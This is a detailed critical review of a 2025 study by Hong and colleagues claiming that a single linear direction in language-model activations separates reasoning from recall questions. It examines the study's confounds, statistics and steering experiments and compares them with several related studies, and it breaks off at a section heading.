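Hong and colleagues partly carried out such a test by pooling questions that differ in format, subject and language. They released the study in March 2025 and published it that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its title follows an earlier claim that a single direction mediates refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Hong and colleagues make a good case that two groups of questions form separate clusters in several models' activations. Their case that reasoning distinguishes the clusters is much weaker, because most of the reasoning questions ask for a calculation.

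### Six sets of questions, one direction per layer

The models are LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. Each comes in a base version, trained to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The questions come from five benchmarks, one of which GPT-4o's scores divide in two:

| Questions | Class | Format | Language | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
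| MMLU-Pro, score above 0.5 | Reasoning | Multiple choice | English | GPT-4o, question by question |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Open answer | English | Whole dataset |
| MGSM | Reasoning | Open answer | Ten languages | Whole dataset |
| MMLU-Pro, score of 0.5 or less | Memory | Multiple choice | English | GPT-4o, question by question |
| PopQA | Memory | Open answer | English | Whole dataset |
| C-Eval, humanities | Memory | Multiple choice | Chinese | Whole dataset |

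MGSM consists of GSM8K problems that people translated by hand. PopQA, by contrast, consists of questions converted from facts in the Wikidata database, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) explains. Any consistent difference between word problems and converted database entries could therefore separate PopQA from the other two sets.

MMLU-Pro is the most informative part of the study because it is the only benchmark with questions in both classes. It has over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each. But its "memory" half is not pure recall. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), models need to write out their reasoning to do well on the benchmark, unlike on MMLU, its more knowledge-driven predecessor.

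The published version adds a check on GPT-4o's scores. Three of the authors independently scored 100 of the MMLU-Pro questions, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's. Agreement among the three, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.880 with the scores reduced to two classes and 0.676 with five. So people who follow the rubric get similar results to GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that the rubric measures reasoning, since everyone used the same one. The rubric also scores "the inference of humanities knowledge" at 0, the same as pure recall.

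Hong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer and call these directions Linear Reasoning Features. The "single direction" of the title is thus one direction per layer, or 32 in LLaMA3-8B. They do not report how similar the directions are across layers.

The study also does not report how many questions came from each set. These counts affect the direction itself as well as its precision, because every question counts equally in its class average. If most of the reasoning questions came from GSM8K and most of the memory questions from PopQA, the direction would largely be the difference between the averages for those two sets.

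The researchers also don't say whether the prompts they used to find the direction included worked examples. In their steering experiments, they put five examples before each MMLU-Pro or C-Eval question, eight before each GSM8K or MGSM question, and none before a PopQA question. If the prompts used to find the direction followed the same format, the examples alone would distinguish GSM8K from PopQA.

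### Two clusters without using the labels

The main evidence for separation is a set of scatter plots. For each base model, Hong and colleagues took activations from one middle layer and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. They plotted every question's position along these two directions. In all four plots, reasoning questions fall mostly on one side and memory questions on the other. Questions of the same class lie close together even when they differ in subject or language.

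The clusters in the PCA plot are the study's strongest evidence. PCA does not use the labels, so the clusters can't result from fitting a direction to the labels. Two random halves of the same questions would overlap in the plot.

The directions PCA finds depend on which questions go into it. If two groups of equal size have average activations a distance $g$ apart, the gap adds $g^2/4$ to the variance along the line between those averages. In the toy model $g$ is 5, so the gap adds 6.25. Unless the activations vary more than this along some other direction, the first component will point roughly along the difference in means, whatever distinguishes the groups.

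Hong and colleagues report this alignment in LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, where the first component captures most of the mean difference. The contrast between the two classes is therefore the main axis of variation in their pool of questions. But a model that represented only subject matter might well produce the same result on a pool of maths problems and trivia.

The plots also include a straight boundary fitted by logistic regression. It uses only the two plotted coordinates, out of 4,096 in LLaMA3-8B, and the researchers give no accuracy for it, so it isn't a substitute for a full linear probe.

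The clusters seem easy to reproduce. A participant in a 2025 training course repeated the analysis on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B and found the same two clusters, though some reasoning questions fell in the memory cluster. In the LessWrong post *Run time steering can surpass post training reasoning task*, the participant attributed these exceptions to leaked training data, but acknowledged not having ruled out other confounds.

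### What the signs show

Hong and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each question's activation and the direction at every layer, including in the tuned versions. In all eight models, the similarity was mostly positive for reasoning questions and mostly negative for memory questions, especially in the middle layers.

The change of sign makes zero look like a natural boundary between two modes. Where the boundary falls actually depends on the lengths of the average activations. Call the averages $\mu_R$ and $\mu_M$. The point halfway between them has the projection

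$$\frac{\mu_R+\mu_M}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu_R-\mu_M}{\lVert\mu_R-\mu_M\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\mu_R\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_M\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_R-\mu_M\rVert}$$

This is zero only if the two averages have the same length. In the toy model their squared lengths are 42 and 3, which gives (42 − 3)/10 = 3.9, the threshold found earlier. The direction separates the two toy questions even though both have positive projections. Unless the researchers first subtracted the overall mean, a step they don't describe, the signs depend partly on whether the two averages have similar lengths. A question near zero is not necessarily halfway between reasoning and recall.

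The base and tuned versions of LLaMA3, Gemma2 and Mistral had very similar cosine values across layers, but those of OLMo2 did not. Hong and colleagues infer that the direction may arise during pre-training, before models learn to follow instructions. That seems right for the separation between reasoning and recall, which already appears in the base models. But tuning could still change the direction, since two versions could have matching cosine values along quite different directions. The researchers do not report the cosine between the base and tuned directions.

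### A two-way split or a spectrum

Hong and colleagues also argue that questions needing more reasoning have larger projections onto the direction. The Spearman rank correlation between the projections of MMLU-Pro questions and GPT-4o's scores was 0.840 for the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 for the base version of Mistral-7B.

These are high correlations, but a simple two-way split could produce them. Suppose that a direction separates two equal groups perfectly and puts the questions within each group in random order. Write each rank as a fraction from 0 to 1. In both rankings, memory questions average 0.25 and reasoning questions average 0.75, so each group lies 0.25 from the overall mean. The covariance between the rankings is then 0.25², or 1/16. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation is

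$$\rho=\frac{1/16}{1/12}=0.75$$

Ties in GPT-4o's scores raise this figure. If it had given only two different scores, the correlation would be $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. The plotted scores take twelve values, so a pure two-way split would give a correlation between 0.75 and 0.87, and both models' correlations fall in that range. If the split is imperfect, graded differences within the classes may also have contributed to the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately within each class would show how much, but the study doesn't report those correlations.

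Those twelve values also jump from 0.40 to 0.60, so the plots contain no questions from the middle of the scale, where a spectrum and a two-way split would differ most. Hong and colleagues do not explain the gap. They say the comparison covers each question in MMLU-Pro, but the p-values on the plots, 5.31×10⁻¹⁶¹ and 2.07×10⁻¹¹⁰, are what the standard formula gives for about 600 questions, a twentieth of the benchmark.

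The same questions were probably among those used to build the direction. The appendix refers to MMLU-Pro questions "used for LiReFs extraction" (LiReFs are Linear Reasoning Features), and the researchers describe no separate set for the correlations. They mention splitting questions into validation and test sets only for choosing the steering strength.

Testing the direction on the same questions used to compute it inflates the results, because each question shifts its class average towards its own activation. Suppose that labels are assigned at random, with $m$ questions in each class, and that activations vary equally and independently in $k$ dimensions. The gap between the two classes along the difference in means will still be about $\sqrt{2k/m}$ standard deviations. With 300 questions per class and $k$ = 4,096, the gap is 5.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC on those same questions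 is 0.9999. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. If $k$ were effectively 50, the gap would be 0.58 standard deviations and the AUROC would be 0.66.

Since the clusters appear in PCA plots, overfitting is unlikely to account for most of the separation. It could still have raised the correlations.

### Reasoning or numbers

Hong and colleagues argue that the direction captures reasoning capability rather than "superficial lexical patterns" because it separates each of the three reasoning sets from each of the three memory sets, regardless of format, subject or language.

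Both classes contain multiple-choice and open questions, and both contain English and other languages, so the direction can't just detect multiple choice or English. Length could explain the separation between some pairs of datasets, since Nabi found that length separates MATH-500 from PopQA with an AUROC of 0.994. It probably can't explain all of them, because the memory half of MMLU-Pro includes long legal scenarios.

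Numbers are much harder to rule out as a confound, because digits stay the same when the format or language changes. Hong and colleagues illustrate reasoning tasks with a list of numbers to sort, a physics question about a 90° pulse lasting 1 μs, and a German word problem about 90 geraniums. Their three memory examples, on polarization, soap bubbles and the beginnings of capitalism in China, contain no numbers.

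The split within MMLU-Pro has the same problem. If GPT-4o applied the scoring guidelines literally, a question with a number and one calculation would score 0.8. A question without numbers would need at least two calculations to pass 0.5, and a purely logical deduction would earn no points. GPT-4o could evidently depart from the guidelines, since one of the worked examples scores 0.35 even though the guidelines add and subtract multiples of 0.1. Even so, the two halves must differ greatly in how often they involve numbers, although they share the same benchmark, language and format.

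Hong and colleagues also plotted MMLU-Pro questions by subject for LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-9B. They conclude that questions from fields as different as physics and history fall in the same region if they require strong reasoning. However, the rubric gives inference in the humanities a score of 0, so the few history questions that count as reasoning are probably those with dates or quantities to work out. If so, the result is weaker evidence against an explanation based on topic.

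The direction could still respond to a question's meaning rather than to digit characters, since a model might represent whether a question calls for a calculation. Hong and colleagues would then be right that the direction is not lexical, but it would be a direction for quantitative questions, not for reasoning in general.

Success on all nine pairs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the direction from all six datasets. As in the example of algebra and logic puzzles, a pooled direction can separate several pairs that share no direction. A better test would build the direction from GSM8K and PopQA alone and apply it unchanged to MMLU-Pro. When every question in a dataset has the same label, even perfect separation can come from format, as it did in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*.

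### Questions on the wrong side or near the boundary

Some questions fell on the side opposite to their label. Hong and colleagues found 184 such questions in MMLU-Pro that LLaMA3-8B also answered incorrectly. The model answers 41.1% of the memory half and 24.2% of the reasoning half correctly, so if the misplaced questions were about as hard as the rest, there were between 240 and 310 in total. The researchers do not say how many questions they searched. The misplaced questions would be only 2 to 3% of the whole benchmark, but at least 40% of a sample of 600.

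The paper prints two of the misplaced questions, which GPT-4o had labelled as memory but which fell on the reasoning side. One asks about the speed of a "4-G" network. The other asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is 4f instead of f, and the model wrongly answered v/4. Hong and colleagues attribute the second error to overthinking. But both questions contain a 4, so a direction that tracks numbers would misplace them too. Two examples are too few to decide between these explanations, though it would be easy to count the numbers in all the misplaced questions.

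Hong and colleagues suspect that when reasoning questions fall on the memory side, the model is reciting answers it saw in training. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If a question on the expected side is taken as support for the direction and one on the other side as a sign of the model's true strategy, no placement can count against the hypothesis. An independent measure of memorisation would help. For example, the GSM8K problems with the lowest projections should be those that a model solves in the original form but fails when the numbers change. The study's overview says that projections correlate strongly with how well models generalise, but the correlations it reports are with GPT-4o's scores.

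Hong and colleagues also added two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, to the plots for LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, and both sets landed near the boundary. They take this as support for a spectrum between reasoning and memory, because programming requires both.

But a prompt unrelated to the distinction could land there too. In the toy model, the activation (2.5, 3, 50) projects to 0.6×2.5 + 0.8×3 = 3.9, exactly on the threshold, although its third entry is unlike anything in either class. Code looks very different from all six sets of questions, so its position may only mean that the direction has little to do with code. Plotting prompts that need neither reasoning nor recall, such as requests to copy a sentence, would help distinguish the two explanations.

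### No held-out accuracy and no full probe

The study reports no accuracy or AUROC for the direction, even in its appendices. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give a rough idea of how accurate it might be. They built a direction in the same way from a similar mix of datasets, and it classified questions with an accuracy of 0.926 in Qwen3-1.7B and above 0.84 in Qwen3-4B. They don't say whether they held those questions out.

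Hong and colleagues also did not compare the direction with a full linear probe, which might correctly classify some of the questions that the direction misplaced. If a probe classified most of them correctly on held-out data, the label would be more decodable than this one direction suggests. If it misplaced the same questions, they might be mislabeled, or the model might process them differently from others with the same label.

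Hong and colleagues included no control for length or vocabulary and no comparison with shuffled labels. Nabi later found that vocabulary alone could separate maths from trivia with an AUROC of 0.991, even after matching for length. Hong and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could run most of these checks without collecting new questions. The most useful check would use only MMLU-Pro questions, match the two halves for subject, length and the presence of numbers, and test the direction on questions not used to build it.

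## Whether steering along the direction changes performance

A projection can sort questions well even if the model's later layers don't use it. Suppose the layers after the toy model's activation use only its third entry. The projection onto (0.6, 0.8, 0) would still separate the arithmetic question from the capital question, but steering along that direction couldn't affect either answer.

Hong and colleagues steered their four base models along the direction to test whether the models use it, and found higher accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. Other researchers already rely on this result. Nabi reports that Xia and colleagues use the direction as a fixed guide while training a model with reinforcement learning. Steering probably has some effect on accuracy, but it is much less clear that it works by making the model reason.

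### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the difference in means:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, r$$

Here $r$ is the unscaled difference between the two class averages, so $\alpha$ = 1 moves a question from the recall average to the reasoning average. In the toy model $r$ = (3, 4, 0), so $\alpha$ = 0.1 raises the capital question's projection from 2.2 to 2.7, still far below the threshold of 3.9.

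Ablation uses the formula that equalised the class means earlier, $h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the unit vector along $r$. It sets every question's projection onto $\hat r$ to 0. The arithmetic question (4, 4, 2) becomes (0.64, −0.48, 2), and the capital question (1, 2, 3) becomes (−0.32, 0.24, 3). In the toy model, 0 is below even the recall average of 1.4, so this ablation puts both questions on the recall side. Setting every projection to 3.9 instead would remove the distinction without favouring either class.

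Addition tests whether the direction can change the model's answers, and ablation tests whether it is necessary for them. The word "mediated" in the title of Hong and colleagues' paper implies something further. A variable mediates an effect when the cause acts through it, so here the type of question would have to influence how the model answers by changing the projection. One could test this by adding 3.4 times $\hat r$ to the capital question's activation, which gives it the arithmetic question's projection, 5.6, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model still treated it as a recall question, the question type would have to act through other parts of the activation.

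Hong and colleagues give the ablation formula but report no results from it, and they don't try swaps. All their causal evidence comes from adding the vector. They add it at one layer, which they don't name, and at every token of the question, although they computed it only from last tokens. Some of the effect may therefore come from token positions where nobody has shown that the direction separates reasoning from recall.

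### Gains on six benchmarks

The researchers used positive values of $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and negative values for memory questions. They tried values in steps of 0.05 on validation questions, then applied the best one to the test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering:

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities |
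|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

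Steering raised test accuracy 22 times, left it unchanged twice and never lowered it. This consistency is meaningful because $\alpha$ was tuned on separate questions. If the steering did nothing useful, it should have lowered test accuracy about as often as it raised it.

The choice of sign is a bigger limitation. The researchers set it from each question's label, so the steering gives the model information about which kind of question it has been given. The experiment can show that steering in the right direction helps, but not that the model's own projection normally determines how it answers.

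Hong and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across task types, domains and languages. The improvements are consistent in sign but vary in size. Scores on the two halves of MMLU-Pro rose by an average of 7.7 and 7.8 percentage points across the four models. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by between 1 and 3 points on average, and 9 of those 16 individual results changed by 1.2 points or less. The researchers give neither error bars nor the number of test questions, so any single gain that small is weak evidence of improvement.

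Good separation didn't guarantee a large effect either. The two classes formed distinct clusters in Mistral-7B, yet steering raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro's reasoning half, compared with 15.5 points in Gemma2-9B.

### GSM8K and its variations

A second experiment varied $\alpha$ from −0.10 to 0.15 for all four models, using GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and the memory half of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy on both sets of maths problems improved as $\alpha$ rose above 0. At negative values, accuracy dropped more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where it rose slightly at −0.05. Accuracy on the memory questions improved steadily as $\alpha$ fell.

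These opposite trends are the study's best evidence that the direction has a specific effect, because a change that helped or harmed the model in general would probably move all the curves the same way.

The shifts are also small. At $\alpha$ = 0.15, a question's representation moves only 15% of the distance between the class averages, so most would stay on the side where they started. The results therefore fit a gradual influence on the model better than a switch between two modes.

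Hong and colleagues conclude that GSM8K problems may have leaked into the models' training data. On this reading, the models answer some of these problems from memory, so steering them towards memory does little harm. They can't answer the new versions in GSM-Symbolic from memory.

Leakage is plausible, but the positive half of the curves doesn't fit it so well. If models were mostly reciting answers to GSM8K, steering them away from memory should lower accuracy, or at least not raise it. Instead, accuracy on the test questions rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. The models might recite some answers and work out others, but testing this would require splitting the curves by problem. The slight improvement at −0.05 may also be noise.

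The comparison is also weak because the templates behind GSM-Symbolic may be easier or harder for these models than GSM8K as a whole. Comparing each template's versions with its original problem would remove any such difference. It would also test the researchers' own definition of memorisation, which implies that a model that stops memorising should become more consistent across versions of a problem. Higher average accuracy doesn't show greater consistency, because a model could solve a few more templates in every version and remain just as inconsistent on the rest.

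### The 184 wrong answers

The case study of misplaced questions is weaker evidence than the benchmark results. Hong and colleagues steered LLaMA3-8B on the 184 of these questions that it had answered incorrectly. Pushing each question towards the side that matched its label raised accuracy from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers.

The test included only questions the model had got wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall. Any disturbance that changed some answers would probably have corrected a few. A model that switched at random to one of the other nine options would be right 11% of the time, and a model's second choice is usually better than random.

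The number of correct answers that steering turned into errors is missing. If 240 to 310 questions were misplaced, as estimated earlier, LLaMA3-8B originally got roughly 60 to 130 of them right. If steering turned 39 of those right answers into errors, the net gain would be zero. The benchmark table doesn't have this problem because it includes every test question.

Both of the case study's printed examples are memory questions, which the researchers corrected by steering the model away from reasoning. This doesn't fit easily with their suggestion that models make reasoning errors when they don't sufficiently activate their capacity for general thinking. In one example, the model changed its answer for the speed of a 4G network from 10 Gbps to a range of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. The researchers call the original error "shallow memory recall", so it is odd that moving the model towards memory fixed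 it. In the other, the steered model explained that the speed of sound depends on the medium and its temperature, not on frequency. That looks at least as much like applying a general rule as the original answer did.

### Random vectors and answer format

Any claim about one direction needs a comparison with others, but Hong and colleagues report none with random directions, the obvious control and one that later researchers used on Qwen3-14B. To run it, one would draw random vectors as long as $r$, tune $\alpha$ for each on the same validation questions, and measure how much they raise test accuracy. Random vectors are unlikely to reproduce all the results, because the reported curves show opposite trends, but they might account for part of the gains.

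*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested a vector meant to increase backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its work, by measuring how often the model wrote "Wait". It compared this vector with random noise, the overall mean activation, an amplified copy of each activation, and vectors built from other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these. But noise alone also had a noticeable effect, so comparing the vector only with an unsteered model would have overstated how much of the effect was specific to that vector.

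The other main worry is that steering might raise accuracy only by helping models finish their answers. Hong and colleagues let models generate only 200 tokens, so a model that had not reached its answer by then would presumably be marked wrong. Suppose LLaMA3-8B without steering finished 65% of its answers to the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions and got 37.2% of the finished ones right. Its accuracy would be 24.2%, which matches the unsteered figure in the table. If steering raised the share of finished answers to 90% and changed nothing else, accuracy would be 33.5%, which matches the steered figure.

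The researchers don't report what share of answers were finished or how long the answers were. The pattern of gains is at least compatible with this explanation. PopQA counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, so format can have little effect on the score, and its largest gain was 2.2 points. But steering can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, which would also keep PopQA's gains small.

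The signs of the effects don't establish whether the direction controls a choice between reasoning and memory. It may mainly control the style of the answer, through how much working a model writes out. More working could help with calculations, while less could help a model reach the answer to a factual question within 200 tokens.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case in which the opening word accounts for most of a steering gain. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without changing the model's weights. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one on six maths benchmarks. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, accuracy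 rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect, and the corresponding word was "Step".

Other steering vectors may work differently from the one that changes the first word. Vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained at earlier layers changed the final activations in a quite different direction from the last-layer vector, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 between the two changes. They also found evidence that the particular direction mattered, since vectors trained at layers 14 and 15 to be orthogonal to the original ones performed worse. Still, the last-layer experiment shows that a better opening can produce a large gain on maths problems. Checking for this in the reasoning-recall experiments would mostly require comparing first words, answer lengths and the number of unfinished answers in the existing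 outputs.

### Two other attempts to steer reasoning

In October 2025, the LessWrong author who reproduced the two clusters in Llama-3.2-1B also reported steering that model. Steering worked best at layer 6, where the model scored about 23% on MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, compared with 10% for guessing. That beat the instruction-tuned version of the same model and nearly matched a reasoning-tuned DeepSeek R1 model.

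This result gives some support to the claim that the intervention can work in a smaller model. However, it comes from the one benchmark on which Hong and colleagues also saw large gains, and choosing the best layer by its results makes the gain look bigger. The author acknowledges the missing controls and says that similar gains from random vectors would cast doubt on whether reasoning directions cause the effect.

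Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared activations on problems the model solved with activations on problems it got wrong or, in another version, on strings of 75 random characters. They used PCA on the differences to find a direction, then added a multiple of it to the activations at the middle layer.

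The researchers tested two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", and describe the improvements as slight. Neither Pythia model could do the harder tasks well enough to test steering on them. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on simple deductions from bAbI, a set of artificial reasoning problems, and on GSM8K. The researchers plot these gains as curves but don't state their size.

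The most interesting result is that the vectors transferred between tasks. A vector from the bAbI deductions raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy almost as much as a vector from GSM8K, and the GSM8K vector also helped with bAbI. The two tasks share little vocabulary, so the vectors probably capture something more general than maths words, though not necessarily reasoning. A contrast between a solved problem and random characters could mostly reflect the presence of readable text or a familiar question format.

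On GSM8K, performance improved when Højer and colleagues subtracted the vector, with $\alpha$ = −2.6 in their examples. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so they had to learn from the results which sign corresponded to better reasoning. They describe no separate validation set for choosing $\alpha$, and they say that the accuracy curve is jagged. Picking the highest point on a jagged curve would show an improvement even if steering did nothing.

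One example suggests that steering can improve performance. When asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two of blue and half as many of white, the unsteered model answered 2.5. The steered model added the step "which is 1 bolt of white fiber" and gave the correct answer, 3. In another example, with $\alpha$ = 3, steering made a correct answer wrong.

Neither of these studies tests whether one particular direction mediates a model's choice between reasoning and recall. The LessWrong experiment shows that adding a reasoning-recall vector can raise a score, and Højer and colleagues show the same for vectors that have nothing to do with recall. If several different contrasts can improve performance, an improvement is not good evidence of mediation by any one of them.

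### When a direction can be read but not used for steering

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for directions that track whether a model's reasoning is on course. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search and marks the points where it backtracks.

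Researchers can label every step of the puzzle exactly. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, but multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 then reaches the target. The trained model solved 71% of puzzles. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the search.

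The researchers then steered with probe weights, with differences in means, and with vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In their main experiment on attention heads, no method corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. Steering with differences in means corrected 5 answers but made 4 correct ones wrong. The optimised vectors corrected 5 and made 3 wrong, and one version of probe steering corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Reversing the sign did not consistently reverse the effect, and steering more often mainly produced more errors.

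Steering changed how long the model's searches were, how often it backtracked, and sometimes whether its final expression was readable. So these directions could alter the model's behaviour without making its reasoning more accurate.

On 256 puzzles, the optimised vectors produced a net gain of 0.8 percentage points, give or take about 2. This rules out effects as large as those on MMLU-Pro, but not the gains of about one point that Hong and colleagues report on several other benchmarks. The model is also tiny, and whether an answer will be correct is a different property from whether a question calls for reasoning. It may be much easier to make a model write out a calculation than to make it calculate correctly.

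The experiment therefore doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, but it bears on whether a direction that separates tasks also mediates performance. Nwadike and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, yet they couldn't use it to control what it predicted, so the clusters in Hong and colleagues' plots can't substitute for causal evidence. The case study of 184 questions would also have been far more informative if it had counted both corrected and spoiled answers, as Nwadike and colleagues do.

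### When steering works but the answer can't be read

The reverse can happen too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being shown how. Nadaf built each vector by taking the average activation after prompts with 15 correct examples of a task and subtracting the average after prompts with 15 incorrect ones. The 12 tasks included naming capitals, forming plurals and finding antonyms. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

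Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words rank highest. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of answers were correct, and the lens counted as successful if the correct word was among its top ten more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Only steering succeeded in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1. One of the largest gaps was in naming capitals with the base version of Llama, where the best steering accuracy was 0.880 and the lens peaked at 0.056 across all layers.

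"Decodable" has a narrower meaning here than in studies of reasoning and recall. The lens shows whether the *answer* appears in the form the model uses for its output. A trained probe might still find the answer, and could very likely tell which task the model was performing. Nadaf acknowledges that early activations may not be in a form the output step can read. The results therefore don't show that steering works along directions that carry no readable information.

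These results show that steering can raise accuracy without supplying new facts. Without examples or steering, Llama's base version named the right capital only 8% of the time. With five examples in the prompt it reached 84%, so it already knew most of the capitals. Steering reached 66.5% on average across eight ways of wording the question. The vector seems to have worked much as the examples did, by getting the model to do a task it could already do. Nadaf likewise interprets function vectors as instructions for a computation.

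Hong and colleagues' vector might work in a similar way, as a substitute for an instruction such as "work this out step by step". Adding it could then improve accuracy even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide how to approach a question. Most of their prompts already contained worked examples, which leaves less for such an instruction to add. They say it remains unclear whether their directions can help with step-by-step prompting. A useful experiment would measure the gains from steering, from the written instruction, and from both together. If steering added nothing once the instruction was there, it would probably be helping by prompting the model in the same way. Testing whether the model normally uses the direction would still require swapping the projections of reasoning and recall questions while leaving the prompts unchanged.

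## A length-matched test on 400 questions

Hong and colleagues never compared their direction with a full linear probe. Nabi did so in August 2026 on Qwen3-0.6B, using held-out questions. One direction separated the two groups of questions almost perfectly, classifying 399 of 400 correctly, and the full 1,024-dimensional probe got the same score. But Nabi also tested a classifier that only counts words, and it got 384 right, so the text alone predicts most of the labels. We also can't tell from scores this close to perfect whether one feature or several separate the groups.

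Nabi put every question into the same prompt template and used five-fold cross-validation at each of the 28 layers, with 320 training questions and 80 test questions per fold.

### Three versions of the dataset

The first version compared MATH-500 with PopQA without controlling for length. PopQA questions are short because each inserts a name into one of 16 templates, such as "In what city was ... born?" (listed in the appendix to *When Not to Trust Language Models*). MATH-500 problems are usually much longer. A classifier given only the token count reached an accuracy of about 0.965 and an AUROC of 0.994. The activations formed two clean clusters in a PCA plot, but a model that tracked only prompt length could have produced the same plot. Nabi therefore treats this version as a diagnostic and not as evidence.

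The second version paired maths problems with PopQA questions of almost the same length. This removed the length difference but left only 20 questions, so presumably only 10 of the 500 maths problems were matched. The two groups still looked separate in a PCA plot, which is mild evidence that length did not fully explain the separation. A probe would have been useless because it would have had about 16 training questions for 1,025 parameters. Even a perfect score on all 20 questions is compatible with a true error rate of 17%.

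For the third version, Nabi added GSM8K and TriviaQA, which brought the pool to 160,624 questions: 500 from MATH-500, 7,473 from GSM8K, 14,267 from PopQA and 138,384 from TriviaQA. Removing duplicates left 97,477. Nabi then grouped the questions into length bins 10 tokens wide and used these to select 200 reasoning and 200 recall questions of similar length.

This version is large enough for cross-validation, and each class now has two sources, so a direction can't separate the classes based on PopQA's templates alone. However, the lengths are less closely matched, and length alone still predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.6475 and an AUROC of 0.6645.

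That leftover AUROC is surprisingly high for matched bins. Suppose that every bin holds equal numbers of both classes, and let $q$ be the chance that a random reasoning question and a random recall question share a bin. When they don't share one, each is equally likely to be the longer. Length can only help within a bin, so its AUROC is at most

$$\frac{1-q}{2}+q=\frac{1+q}{2}$$

An AUROC of 0.6645 requires $q$ to be at least 0.33, the value for questions spread evenly over three bins, a range of 30 tokens. So either the 400 questions have a narrow range of lengths or the match between bins is only approximate. If the range is narrow, the sample probably consists of unusually short maths problems and unusually long trivia questions. Nabi doesn't report how many of the 400 came from each dataset, so one pair of datasets could dominate the comparison.

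### The results

| Classifier | Best layer | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means direction | 18 | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Probe-weight direction | 12 | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Full 1,024-dimensional probe | 12 | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | – | 0.9600 | 0.9911 | 16 |
| Prompt length only | – | 0.6475 | 0.6645 | 141 |
| Probe with random labels | – | 0.4875 | 0.4816 | 205 |

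TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency") turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. In the usual version, each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Among 320 training questions, a word from the prompt template appears in all of them, so its count is multiplied by $\log(320/320)=0$. The count of a word that appears in only 8 questions is multiplied by $\log 40 = 3.69$. A classifier trained on these numbers learns which words go with which class, without using activations or word order.

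The second and third rows had to agree because a binary probe outputs only one projection. The informative comparison is between the first and third rows.

The random-label row is at chance, as expected. But a probe that detected only vocabulary would also pass this control, so the TF-IDF row matters much more.

### One error in 400

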